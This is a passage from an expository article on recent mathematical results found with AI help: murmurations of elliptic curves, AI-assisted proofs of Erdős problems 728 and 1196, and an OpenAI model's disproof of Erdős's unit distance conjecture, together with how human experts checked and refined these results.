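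In *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves*, Wachs (2026) withdrew a claim from an earlier version that the size of a curve's Tate–Shafarevich group carries information about the *a_p* that the other standard invariants lack. For curves of rank 0, the size listed in the tables is calculated from four of those other invariants, so it adds no information beyond what those four provide together.

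The gain in 2022 was therefore a new question: why do these averages oscillate, and what curve do they follow? Machine learning prompted it, and Lee and his colleagues recognised that it was new and worth asking. In a 2026 article, they concluded that posing meaningful questions still depends deeply on human understanding. Their work on murmurations is good evidence that it did in this case, but little evidence of what later systems can do, since logistic regression cannot pose questions and researchers have since begun to test whether language models can pose good ones. Lee and his colleagues also wrote in the 2026 article that people were needed for formal proofs, which stopped being true within months.

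### Zubrilina's formula

Sutherland computed a new set of more than a billion curves and found that the wave keeps its shape at larger conductors if one plots it against *p*/*N*, the prime divided by the conductor. He described his findings to two leading number theorists, Peter Sarnak and Michael Rubinstein, and neither knew of an explanation.

Sarnak's student Nina Zubrilina found the first proof in 2023, for modular forms. These are highly symmetric functions, each with a weight, a level that is analogous to the conductor, a root number, and a sequence of coefficients. Each elliptic curve with rational coefficients corresponds to a form of weight 2 with the same *a_p*. Andrew Wiles proved much of this correspondence on the way to Fermat's Last Theorem. Most forms of weight 2 do not come from such curves.

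Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, multiplied each form's coefficient at *p* by its root number, which merges the two mirror-image waves into one. She then averaged over all forms whose levels lie close to *N* and have no repeated prime factor. As *p* and *N* grow, this average approaches a fixed function of *y* = *p*/*N*. For weight 2 the function is

*M*(*y*) = 7.86√*y* − 17.03*y* + 3.97 [√(4*y* − 1) + *ν*(2)√(4*y* − 4) + *ν*(3)√(4*y* − 9) + …]

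with rounded constants. The bracket includes only those terms with a positive number under the root, and *ν*(*r*) is a factor between 1 and 2 that depends on the prime factors of *r*.

The wave can be seen in this formula. While *y* is below 1/4 the bracket is empty, and the function rises from zero and then falls, turning negative at about *y* = 0.21. At *y* = 1/4 the first square root enters and makes the function rise again. Further square roots enter at *y* = 1, *y* = 9/4 and so on. For a prime near 1,000 and levels near 10,000, *M*(*y*) is only about 0.8, whereas a single *a_p* can lie anywhere between −63 and 63, so the wave shows up only in averages over many forms.

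The proof explains the square roots, which come from the average size of class numbers. A classical result called a trace formula turns the sum over all forms of level *N* into a sum of class numbers, which count the essentially different expressions *ax*² + *bxy* + *cy*² with a given discriminant, *b*² − 4*ac*. The discriminants here are the negative values of *r*²*N*² − 4*pN* for whole numbers *r*, so a new value of *r* enters each time *y* = *p*/*N* passes *r*²/4. Class numbers are irregular, but on average they grow like the square root of the discriminant's size. That square root is *N*√(4*y* − *r*²) here. Averaging over nearby levels smooths out the irregularities and leaves the formula.

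Zubrilina's proof needed repairs. She stated the trace formula with one factor outside a sum instead of inside it, and her argument then left the factor out. The factor equals 1 for weight 2, so this error did not affect the case closest to elliptic curves. Almost three years after she posted the proof, Nelson, Ross and colleagues (2026) restored the factor and fixed several other technical points in *On murmurations*. They also found a flaw in a later theorem that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and proved that theorem without the assumption. They credit the strategy and the main framework to Zubrilina.

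### What is proved and what is open

Zubrilina pointed out that her theorem does not explain murmurations for elliptic curves, which make up a very sparse subset of the forms of weight 2. The elliptic curve wave also has a different shape: her function first turns negative at about *y* = 0.21, whereas the average in Wachs's data on 168,760 classes of rank-0 curves does so at about 0.11. The two averages are constructed differently, since hers combines both root numbers and leaves out many levels, but she also found that the best-fitting curve for the elliptic data does not match her function.

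Sawin and Sutherland (2025), in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, gave the first explicit formula for murmurations of elliptic curves. They wrote each curve as *y*² = *x*³ + *Ax* + *B* and ordered the curves by height, the larger of 4|*A*|³ and 27*B*². The wave had disappeared in earlier attempts to use this order. It reappeared when they compared the curves' *a_p* values at primes in a fixed proportion to each curve's conductor, as Jonathan Bober had suggested.

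Their formula is a conjecture. They proved a version in which numbers without small prime factors replace the primes, and thought a proof for the primes themselves would be very difficult. The formula fits curves up to height 2²⁸ well, apart from a small downward bias that shrinks as the height grows. They considered whether curves of rank 2 cause the bias, but the share of such curves rises over the range in which the bias falls. They called the prospects of even a partial proof "grim" for curves ordered by conductor, the original order, because mathematicians have proved almost no statistical theorems about curves in that order.

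There are more proofs for families in which a trace formula or a similar tool is available. *Murmurations of modular forms in the weight aspect* (Bober, Booker et al., 2023) keeps the level at 1 and lets the weight grow. *Murmurations in the Depth Aspect for Maass and Modular Forms* (Tomczak, 2026) treats levels that are powers of a single prime. Both results assume versions of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original conjecture to other L-functions. Tomczak needs it only for Dirichlet L-functions, the simplest family after the Riemann zeta function, and the AI proof of November 2026 covers these. Bober et al. also need it for the L-functions of modular forms, where it remains an assumption.

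Burrin, Kuperberg and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations in the depth aspect*, credit Sarnak with a general framework that links murmurations to the zeros of L-functions nearest the centre of symmetry. Averages over these zeros behave differently for primes much smaller than the conductor *N* and primes much larger than it, and murmurations appear in between. This helps explain why the wave depends on *p*/*N* and why it occurs in so many families.

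Language models have played a small part in the later work, judging by what its authors disclose. Cardi's *Joint level-weight murmurations* (2026) lets level and weight grow together and assumes no unproved hypothesis. He developed the results and arguments first, then used ChatGPT for editing and for expanding some details of the proofs.

Hua and Mok (2026), in *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation*, conjectured that coefficients at prime powers such as *p*² and *p*³ follow the same wave as those at primes when plotted at *p*²/*N* and *p*³/*N*. They proved it for one family of forms of weight 2. They then added a few of these coefficients to the inputs of a classifier like the one that started the subject, and its accuracy in predicting root numbers rose by about 0.74 percentage points. ChatGPT wrote the code for that experiment, and they mention no other use of ChatGPT.

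## AI solutions to problems on Erdős's lists

Unlike the researchers who found murmurations, people working on Paul Erdős's problems start with an existing question. He left more than a thousand, many of them short enough to paste into a chatbot, and amateurs and professionals have been doing so since late 2025.

Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who posed problems all his life, mostly about whole numbers, networks and arrangements of points, and offered cash prizes for some of them. In early 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's problems for his own use. He told Quanta Magazine that he put the list on a website so that he could reach it from anywhere, and half expected nobody else to use it. ChatGPT wrote the code for the site. Bloom hoped that modern techniques would settle the more obscure problems and leave a core of interesting ones.

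Each entry gives the problem, its status, the partial results Bloom knows of and the papers they come from, with a discussion thread underneath. An "open" label means only that Bloom knows of no solution. Somebody may have published one that he missed, or hardly anyone may have tried to solve the problem.

Early in 2026 the site had 1,179 problems, 483 of them solved. On 1 September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI systems, reported 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, which leaves 565 solved. The rise of 82 includes solutions by people and old solutions that came to light, as well as AI proofs.

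### Old papers and easy proofs

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* traces the run of AI solutions to an evening in October 2025, when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing the site. ChatGPT found a published solution to problem 339, which Bloom had listed as open. Most of the early successes were literature searches like this one. They are useful, since mathematicians can hardly use a theorem they have forgotten, but they add no new mathematics.

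In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, proved problem 124. The proof was new, though Bloom called it very simple in hindsight and was surprised that Erdős had missed it. He also pointed out that an earlier paper asked a harder version of the question, which remained unsolved, and that mathematicians may not have spent 30 years working on a problem that has been open that long.

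Around the same time, Liam Price, who has no advanced training in mathematics, and Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, were giving a free version of ChatGPT open problems picked at random from the site. An AI researcher then bought each of them a subscription to the Pro version. Barreto later obtained the proof of problem 728, and Price the proof of problem 1196.

### Problem 728

The factorial *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. In 1975, Erdős and three co-authors asked how large *k* = *a* + *b* − *n* can be if *a*! *b*! divides *n*! *k*!. For example, 8! × 6! divides 12! × 2!, with *k* = 2. As worded on the site, the question allowed trivial solutions. If *b* = *n*, then *k* = *a*, so the two products are identical and *k* can be as large as one likes.

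The version that the AI systems proved rules this out by keeping *a* and *b* below a fixed fraction of *n*. Even with this restriction, *k* can be as large as any chosen multiple of log *n* for infinitely many *n*. Sothanaphan (2026) translated the proof from Lean into ordinary mathematics in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*.

The proof takes *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. The condition then becomes that C(*m* + *k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*), where C(*r*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* things from *r*. With *k* = 2, this holds for *m* = 6, because C(8, 2) = 28 divides C(12, 6) = 924. It fails for *m* = 4, because C(6, 2) = 15 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70.

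A nineteenth-century theorem of Ernst Kummer gives the reason. A prime *p* divides C(2*m*, *m*) as many times as there are carries when adding *m* to itself in base *p*. In base 3, 4 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 22 involves no carries, so 3 does not divide C(8, 4) = 70, although it does divide 15. In base 2, 6 is written 110, and 110 + 110 = 1100 involves two carries, so 2 divides C(12, 6) = 924 twice, as often as it divides 28.

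On the other side, the power of *p* dividing C(*m* + *k*, *k*) is no higher than the highest power of *p* dividing any one of *m* + 1, …, *m* + *k*. So it is enough to find an *m* that produces many carries in every base while none of the next *k* numbers is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime. Sothanaphan calls such an *m* "carry-rich" and "spike-free".

Primes above 2*k* never make a number *m* fail. If a high power of such a prime *p* divides one of the *k* numbers after *m*, then the last digits of *m* in base *p* are all large, and every large digit forces a carry. For primes up to 2*k*, the proof uses a counting argument. At least a third of the digits of a typical number are large enough to force a carry, and high powers of these primes rarely divide any of the next *k* numbers. The numbers between *M* and 2*M* that fail for some prime up to 2*k* are therefore too few to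 fill the interval, so at least one number works for all of these primes.

On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a formal proof that Aristotle had produced from an informal argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. Other users of the site pointed out that the problem's wording was vague, agreed on what Erdős must have meant, and judged the result to be partial. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could cover the agreed version. It answered yes, and Aristotle finished the new formal proof on 6 January. For a while people believed that somebody had also supplied a mathematical hint, but Barreto explained that nobody had, and Tao vouched for this.

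Lean checked the logic. The user KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found none for this one. ChatGPT supplied much of the wording of Sothanaphan's account, and he checked all of it by hand. He describes Problem 728 as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully solved by AI working autonomously.

The AI proof shared ideas with a 2015 paper by Carl Pomerance, which also used Kummer's theorem and the random-looking behaviour of digits. Pomerance had proved that for any fixed *k*, the number *m* + *k* divides C(2*m*, *m*) for almost every *m*. The AI proof lets *k* grow with *m* and has a more complicated divisor. On 11 January, in reply to questions from users of the site, Pomerance said that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his old argument and adding a lemma, which turned out to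 be identical to one in the AI proof. He soon wrote this up and proved a much stronger result, allowing *k* up to exp(0.8√(log *m*)) for almost every *m*. When *m* has a thousand digits, this bound is about 5 × 10¹⁶. Tao had already noticed that the AI argument also gives a bound of this form.

The answer to problem 728 was new but used an established technique, and a specialist could reach it within days of being asked. AI systems also solved problems 729 and 401, on 10 and 11 January. People then saw that small changes to the argument for 728 would solve both, so the three problems newly marked as solved on the site needed only one idea.

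### Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The set of primes is primitive, and so is {4, 6, 9}. Erdős gave each primitive set a score by adding up 1/(*a* log *a*) over its members *a*, which comes to about 0.32 for {4, 6, 9}. The primes score about 1.637, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved in 2022 that no primitive set scores more. In the 1960s, Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of the set is at least *x*, the maximum score falls to 1 as *x* grows. The best proven bound had been Lichtman's, about 1.399.

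Price, then 23, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt on 13 April 2026, without knowing the problem's history. The model produced a proof in about 80 minutes. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Price sent the proof to Barreto, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "actually quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant.

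Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and four others then rebuilt the argument. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a random walk through the divisors of a number. Each step divides the current number by one of its divisors that is a power of a prime, chosen at random, until the walk reaches 1. For 12, these divisors are 2, 4 and 3, where 2 and 4 each have weight log 2 and 3 has weight log 3. The weights add up to log 12, so the probabilities are about 28%, 28% and 44%. Number theorists call these weights the von Mangoldt function and have used them for over a century.

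Each number on the walk divides the one before it, so a walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. Alexeev and colleagues also run the walk upwards from 1, with probabilities chosen so that its chance of visiting each large number *n* is very close to 1/(*n* log *n*). The sum of these chances over a primitive set is the chance that the walk meets the set, which cannot exceed 1. For sets of large numbers, this sum is almost exactly Erdős's score, so the score cannot be much more than 1.

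In hindsight, the earlier proofs also used a walk, though nobody described them that way. That walk always divides by the largest prime factor, so it goes from 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. In a May 2026 blog post on the paper, Tao explains that this walk is more likely to visit numbers whose largest prime factor is unusually small. This bias makes the resulting bound about 1.78 times too large, and Lichtman had removed only part of that excess, reaching a bound of 1.399. The von Mangoldt weights remove the bias entirely. Because they always add up to log *n*, however *n* factorises, the chance of visiting a large number can depend almost entirely on its size.

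Lichtman had been trying to follow the second-largest prime factor, then the third and so on, which led to increasingly hard optimization problems. In the discussion below Bloom's entry, *Erdős Problem #1196*, he wrote that it was satisfying to see the AI proof cut through this "Gordian knot". Tao told Scientific American that people who had worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". He called the result a nice achievement but said its long-term significance was undecided.

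The model combined existing ingredients, random chains and the von Mangoldt weights, in a way that was new for this kind of problem. The combinatorialist David Lubell had used random chains similarly in 1966, for families of sets in which no set contains another. People developed the general theory around the model's combination.

### Luck, and what followed

Nobody knows how the model arrived at the combination. OpenAI shows users only a summary of a model's chain of thought, and the von Mangoldt function does not appear in this one. In the thread, Tao raised the possibility of survivor bias, since people were running thousands of copies of these models on Erdős's problems and reporting almost only the successes. A good idea might just be a lucky result among a great many attempts. He asked for repeat runs without internet access and a commitment to report failures as well.

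Arb Research, a consultancy, sent Tao ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, which it had asked not to search the internet. On a quick reading, Tao found that eight contained a claimed proof and two described the conjecture only as plausible. Almost all of them used an approach based on finding a random chain that visits each number often enough, though none relied on the von Mangoldt walk as centrally as Price's proof does. If most of those proofs are right, the model could prove the conjecture by several routes, so luck is a poor explanation for its success. Specialists had missed these routes because their first step led in a different direction.

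The method has settled other questions. Another unaided run of GPT-5.4 Pro proved problem 1217, a conjecture about infinite sequences in which each number divides the next. With help from OpenAI's models, Alexeev and colleagues also proved a corrected form of a 2013 conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, and showed that no primitive set of even numbers scores more than the set containing only 2. They found a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem as well. People suggested the walk and the main inequalities, and the model helped with the proof. Others have adapted the method to polynomials and permutations. It has not worked on a version of the problem for real numbers, where exact divisibility no longer provides a chain to follow.

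The company Math Inc. used its AI system Gauss to formalize a version of the proof of Problem 1196 in Lean. Tao wrote that AI had made it extremely fast to find and check the proof, but that digesting it was slower and needed expert human attention. The paper went online three weeks after Price's prompt. That is quick for digesting a proof, and it helped that Lichtman had spent years on the subject and wanted the answer.

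### Working through the whole list

In May 2026, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that a mathematician chooses a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. He said the best autonomous AI mathematics had instead come from "trawling through entire problem lists" and solving some of the problems. Litt called this a vast expansion of the attention that problems receive, and thought it might help people decide where to direct their own attention.

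Both solutions fit his description. Price told Scientific American that he was just "doing Erdős problems", as he sometimes did, to see what the AI would come up with. For problems 728 and 1196, the model needed to try an available line of argument that nobody had pursued far enough. Going through a list is a good way to find such cases, but a person with limited working time has little reason to do it.

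Someone must still read the proofs, though, and most have no reader like Lichtman. In August 2026, a substantial number of the dozens of AI-written proofs on the site still had no expert to vouch for them. Tao thought many of the proofs were probably correct, but several submitters said they were not qualified to check their own submissions. Litt is impressed by the best results, but he also complained of "pollution of the commons by AI-generated nonsense" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*.

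The failures also matter for judging the systems. In the same article Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Adamczewski and Bloom measured a success rate in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom picked 68 of the 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, and five AI systems tried to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The rate for the whole list would probably be higher, since Bloom chose hard problems.

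After AI systems solved several of the easier Erdős problems, some people concluded that all of Erdős's problems were trivial and had stayed open only because nobody had tried them. Bloom objected on 16 April 2026 in a blog post titled, half in jest, "Top 10 Erdős Problems". He later wrote that mathematicians had studied many of the problems intensively for decades, and that even failed attempts had produced deep techniques. He expected AI to make progress on at least a couple of the ten eventually. An OpenAI model settled one of them, the unit distance problem, about a month after the post.

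## The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem, one of the ten on Bloom's list, asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that this number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Litt called this the first autonomously produced AI result that he found exciting in itself.

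### Erdős's grid

A row of *n* points spaced 1 apart has *n* − 1 pairs at distance 1, and a square grid of *n* points with the same spacing has nearly 2*n*. The choice of distance doesn't matter, because any set of points can be enlarged or shrunk, so the aim is to find an arrangement in which a single distance occurs as often as possible.

Erdős kept the square grid but counted a longer distance. A step of *a* places across and *b* places up has length √(*a*² + *b*²), and 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². Each sum gives eight steps, since the two numbers can be swapped and either can be negative, so 16 different steps have length √65. In a grid of 100 by 100 points, 72,144 pairs are that far apart, compared with 19,800 pairs of adjacent points.

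As in Avigad's example, these sums come from multiplying a complex factor of 5, 2 + *i* or 2 − *i*, by one of 13, 3 + 2*i* or 3 − 2*i*. Rotating each of the four products by multiples of 90° gives the 16 steps. Every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 factors this way. Including the next one, 17 = (4 + *i*)(4 − *i*), doubles the number of steps to 32, each of length √1105.

Each new prime *p* doubles the number of steps, but the grid has to be wider than the steps, so it needs about *p* times as many points. If there were infinitely many primes close to 101, the number of steps would double each time *n* grew 101-fold. Every point would then have about *n*^0.15 partners, and the total number of pairs would be around *n*^1.15. But there are only finitely many small primes, so Erdős had to use larger and larger ones, and his total is only *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* can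 be close to 0.69. By that formula, the extra exponent is about 0.13 when *n* is 10¹⁰⁰ and 0.09 when *n* is 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and it tends to zero as *n* grows.

Erdős also showed that the number of pairs is at most a constant times *n*^(3/2), using the fact that two circles of the same size cross at most twice. Joel Spencer, Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984, and nobody has lowered it since. Erdős conjectured that his grid was essentially the best arrangement, so that no fixed exponent above 1 was possible. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982, and had raised the prize to $500 by 1995. There was some evidence for the conjecture, since most other ways of measuring distance in the plane had been shown to obey it and no one had improved on the grid.

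### One small prime used many times

The new construction gets around the shortage of small primes by using a larger number system, in which a single prime splits into many factors.

A number field consists of everything that ordinary arithmetic can produce from the fractions and a few extra numbers, such as *i* or √5. Its degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one member. Numbers of the form *a* + *bi* make a field of degree 2, and numbers of the form *a* + *bi* + *c*√5 + *di*√5 make one of degree 4. Each field has its own whole numbers and its own primes. In the first field, 101 splits into the pair 10 + *i* and 10 − *i*. In the second, it splits into four factors, which form two such pairs. In a field of degree 2*f*, an ordinary prime can split into *f* pairs, and there are then 2*ᶠ* ways to choose one factor from each pair, as many as *f* primes of similar size can give in the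 first field.

The points come from the whole numbers of such a field, but a disc can contain infinitely many of these. For example, √5 − 2 is about 0.24, and its powers get arbitrarily close to zero. However, each number in the field has several versions, which come from changing the signs of the roots. The other version of √5 − 2 is −√5 − 2, about −4.24, and its powers grow quickly. Only finitely many whole numbers have all their versions within a given distance of zero. These correspond to the points of a regular lattice in 2*f* dimensions that lie inside a bounded window. Keeping only one version of each number projects these points onto the plane, and no two land in the same place.

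The construction also needs many steps of length exactly 1. These are numbers whose absolute value, or distance from zero, is 1, such as (10 + *i*)/(10 − *i*) = (99 + 20*i*)/101. The model worked with fields in which a number that has absolute value 1 in one version has it in all of them, so adding such a number to a point moves it by 1 in every version. A point that isn't near the edge of the window stays inside it, and in the plane it lands exactly one unit from where it began. The denominators can be handled by allowing a fixed power of 101 in the denominator of every point.

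If every factor of 101 were a number in the field, each combination of factors would give a step, but in most fields this fails. With √−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four numbers factorises further. Number theorists restore unique factorisation with ideals, which are sets of numbers that stand in for the missing factors. The ideals of a field fall into finitely many classes, the number of which is called the class number, and dividing one ideal by another from the same class gives an actual number.

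By the pigeonhole principle, if a million combinations are sorted into a thousand classes, some class contains at least a thousand of them. Dividing the members of that class by one of them gives a thousand actual numbers, and dividing each number by its complex conjugate gives a step of length 1. The argument proves that the steps exist without identifying which class they come from.

For this to help, the class number must be much smaller than the number of combinations. The class number is at most about as large as the field's discriminant, which measures how thinly the field's whole numbers are spread. In most sequences of fields, the discriminant grows too fast as the degree rises. The proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which the discriminant grows no faster than a fixed number raised to the power of the degree, and 101 splits completely in every field.

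In the 1960s, Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to prove that such a sequence, called an infinite class field tower, exists. The symmetries of the fields in the tower form a group, which can be described by a few generators and the relations between them. If the number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of the number of generators, the group is infinite and so is the tower. Alon and colleagues give an example in which only the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 can divide the discriminant. Their group has five generators and at most five relations, and forcing 101 to split adds one more. The total is at most six relations, which is less than 25/4, so the tower is infinite.

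In a field of degree 2*f*, the window holds at most *Aᶠ* points, and each point has on average at least *Bᶠ* partners, for fixed numbers *A* and *B*. The class number and the points lost near the edge reduce *B*, but *B* stays above 1. Since *Bᶠ* is the same power of *Aᶠ* for every *f*, the number of pairs is at least *n* raised to a fixed exponent above 1, which Erdős thought impossible.

### From the model's proof to a few pages

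OpenAI (2026) describes the system as a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems. Lijie Chen ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Sawhney checked the result before OpenAI sent it to outside experts. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then improved the write-up with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. plby later posted *Erdos90*, a formal Lean proof of the original argument.

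The model's version used many primes, each of them once. Every extra prime that must split adds a relation to the group, and allowing more relations means letting more primes into the discriminant, so the gain from the splitting primes competes with the growth of the discriminant. The model noted that the number of relations allowed grows with the square of the number of generators, so the gain from splitting eventually outweighs the larger discriminant. Alon and colleagues call this "unnecessarily subtle". After reading the proof, Will Sawin of Princeton saw that one prime is enough if one uses a high power of it. Sharing *k* copies of 101 between the two factors of each pair gives *k* + 1 possibilities per pair instead of two. One can make *k* as large as one likes without changing the tower, so the competition disappears. Victor Wang, who suggested a simpler kind of tower, thought the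 verification went smoothly partly because the digested proof takes only a few pages for someone with a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory, and a slightly longer one might have found fewer willing readers.

The model's proof gave no value for the exponent. Alon and colleagues gave the first explicit one, 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. With that exponent, the extra factor over *n* reaches 2 only when *n* has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits. The excess over 1 is so small mainly because they chose the smallest *k* that works, roughly 7.6 × 10¹⁷. Doubling *k* in their formula raises the excess to about 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰, so they were clearly not trying to get the largest exponent they could.

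In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) aimed for a large exponent and reached 1.014, in a paper about as long as OpenAI's original write-up. The model's proof required primes that split completely, and the smallest such primes are typically enormous. Sawin allowed the primes to split less than completely, which let him use 22 primes between 2 and 179, each to its own power. He also replaced the class number with a smaller quantity that serves the same purpose.

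Others improved his figure within days. *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a public table of the known bounds, lists 1.0318 on 21 May from a forum user who kept Sawin's argument and used ChatGPT to choose better sets of primes. By about 25 May a contributor named Naslund had reached 1.03583, with ChatGPT's help and several changes to the proof itself. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) turned the choice of primes into a standard optimisation problem for a computer. When Tao reviewed the subject in July, 1.03583 was still the record. Sawin also proved that no choice of fields and primes can take this method past 1.243, so it cannot reach 4/3.

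These exponents describe what happens for enormous *n*. If we take both formulas at face value, Sawin's sets overtake Erdős's grid only when *n* has around 10²¹ digits. Sawhney told Scientific American that the new arrangement is too hard to draw, even with few dots.

A simpler proof of a weaker result followed soon afterwards. In The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, Anthropic staff say their model found a "cute, simple proof", often by a different path from OpenAI's. Tao worked through the resulting construction in his blog post *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). The construction uses fields generated by *i* and the square roots of many primes, so it needs no infinite tower. The degree and the number of splitting primes both grow, and the number of unit-distance pairs is *n*^(1 + *c*/log log log *n*). That beats the grid and refutes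 Erdős's strongest version of the conjecture, though the term *c*/log log log *n* still shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote a one-page disproof of the strongest version, which *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false* formalizes in Lean.

Tao places the three constructions on one scale. Erdős fixed the degree and let the number of primes grow, OpenAI's model fixed the primes and let the degree grow, and the construction found with Mythos does some of each. Tao can easily imagine a history in which people or machines found the middle construction first and then improved it by adding the tower, which would have made the solution two moderate steps from Erdős's 1946 construction. Instead, the solution came in a single jump, and people worked out the intermediate steps afterward.

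### Why nobody had found it

Sawin explains why the natural generalisation of Erdős's grid does not look promising. The grid consists of the whole numbers *a* + *bi*, which suggests trying another field in which the small primes split well, and taking more and more of its whole numbers, as Erdős did. But a growing set of points needs all the splitting primes up to a growing limit, so the few small primes, where fields differ, become a negligible part of the total. For the rest, a version of the prime number theorem gives the same leading term in every field, and the result is exactly Erdős's bound again.

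The smaller correction terms also show no trend that would suggest moving to fields of higher degree. Sawin shows that they depend mostly on the zeros of a function attached to the field, a relative of the Riemann zeta function. The terms oscillate, so any given field does better at some sizes and worse at others. The advantage appears only if one stops enlarging the set within a field and raises the degree instead, so it cannot be found by studying a single field.

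The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman came closer than most to finding a counterexample. On Boris Alexeev's suggestion, he briefly looked for one in families of fields of bounded degree. He also thought of raising the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. One must choose the size of the primes, the size of the window and the amount of splitting all at once, with little intuition to help, and he gave up. He doesn't find anything in the finished solution very surprising, but he warns that it is always tempting to call a completed proof obvious.

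Few others had looked in this direction. According to Bloom, to find this disproof a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős kept saying was true, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that the right towers already existed. Each of these is unlikely, and it is very unlikely that one person would meet them all.

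Tsimerman's doubts also appear in the abridged chain of thought that OpenAI published. One passage contains the objection that if the degree grew, the set of points would grow too and cancel the gain. In another, the enormous degree is described as "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Arul Shankar, a number theorist who read the text, reports that most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample. The model dropped ideas quickly until it reached the crucial one, and then worked through it methodically. The published text is the best evidence there is about how the model found the proof, but outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

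### What it taught, and whose idea it was

Alon and colleagues each added a personal comment to their paper, and the comments disagree. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether we now understand discrete geometry better. He says the result shows that number theory, including deep number theory, has far more to offer such problems than anyone suspected. But he thinks some people in the field will be disappointed, because a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed powerful new geometric tools or revealed some hidden structure, and the counterexample supplies neither.

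Later work supports both halves of that answer. Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Schildkraut (2026) gave a talk at Stanford on a disproof of another Erdős conjecture, found with Bloom, Sawin and Dmitrii Zhelezov. Erdős conjectured in 1974 that, for any large set of numbers, at least one of two counts must be nearly the square of the set's size: the number of different sums of two members or the number of different products. For example, {1, 2, 3, 4} has 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} has 10 sums and 7 products. The disproof, for sets of real numbers, uses fields of high degree with small discriminants, and Schildkraut says the unit distance result inspired it. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), this disproof was mostly human work, and the ideas it needed already existed, although the right combination was hard to find.

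*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) uses similar fields to settle the exponent in a question about arrangements of points and lines. Its author credits the decisive new idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro. By then Cosmin Pohoata had proposed the terms "vertical amplification" for raising the degree and "horizontal amplification" for adding primes, and Tao had adopted both. Within seven weeks, the result had a short proof, a common scale for comparing it with related results, its own terminology and at least two applications. Canonicalization, the last of Tao's stages, normally takes far longer.

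Yet the result doesn't explain why there can't be even more unit distances. Because of the new interest, Senger (2026) made public an unfinished attempt to lower the exponent 4/3, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*. Tao explains why this is so hard. If a parabola replaces the unit circle, 4/3 is the exact answer to the corresponding question, so any improvement must use a property that circles have and parabolas lack. The new method doesn't provide one.

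Sawin also found serious obstacles to using the method on two related problems, the unit distance problem in three dimensions and the problem of how few different distances *n* points can have. In the second, a small prime *p* improves the count by a factor of only about 1 + 1/*p* for each of its factors in the field, which is too little to make up for the discriminant.

Shankar is the most emphatic about originality. He thinks the paper shows that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. He points to two changes of perspective. First, the model fixed the primes and varied the field, whereas Erdős fixed the field and varied the primes. Second, it used a tower of fields whose degree keeps rising rather than a family of fixed degree. The first change is familiar in some parts of number theory, but the second is much rarer, especially in a problem set in a fixed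 number of dimensions.

Most of the individual parts of the proof come from earlier work. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh used a similar pigeonhole argument to study class groups. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split, which is more than the proof needs. Hendrik Lenstra and others had used infinite towers to make codes and sphere packings. A high-dimensional lattice is a natural thing to try in those problems, which are themselves high-dimensional, but not for points in a plane. Alon and colleagues single out the growing degree as the new ingredient, which seems fair to me.

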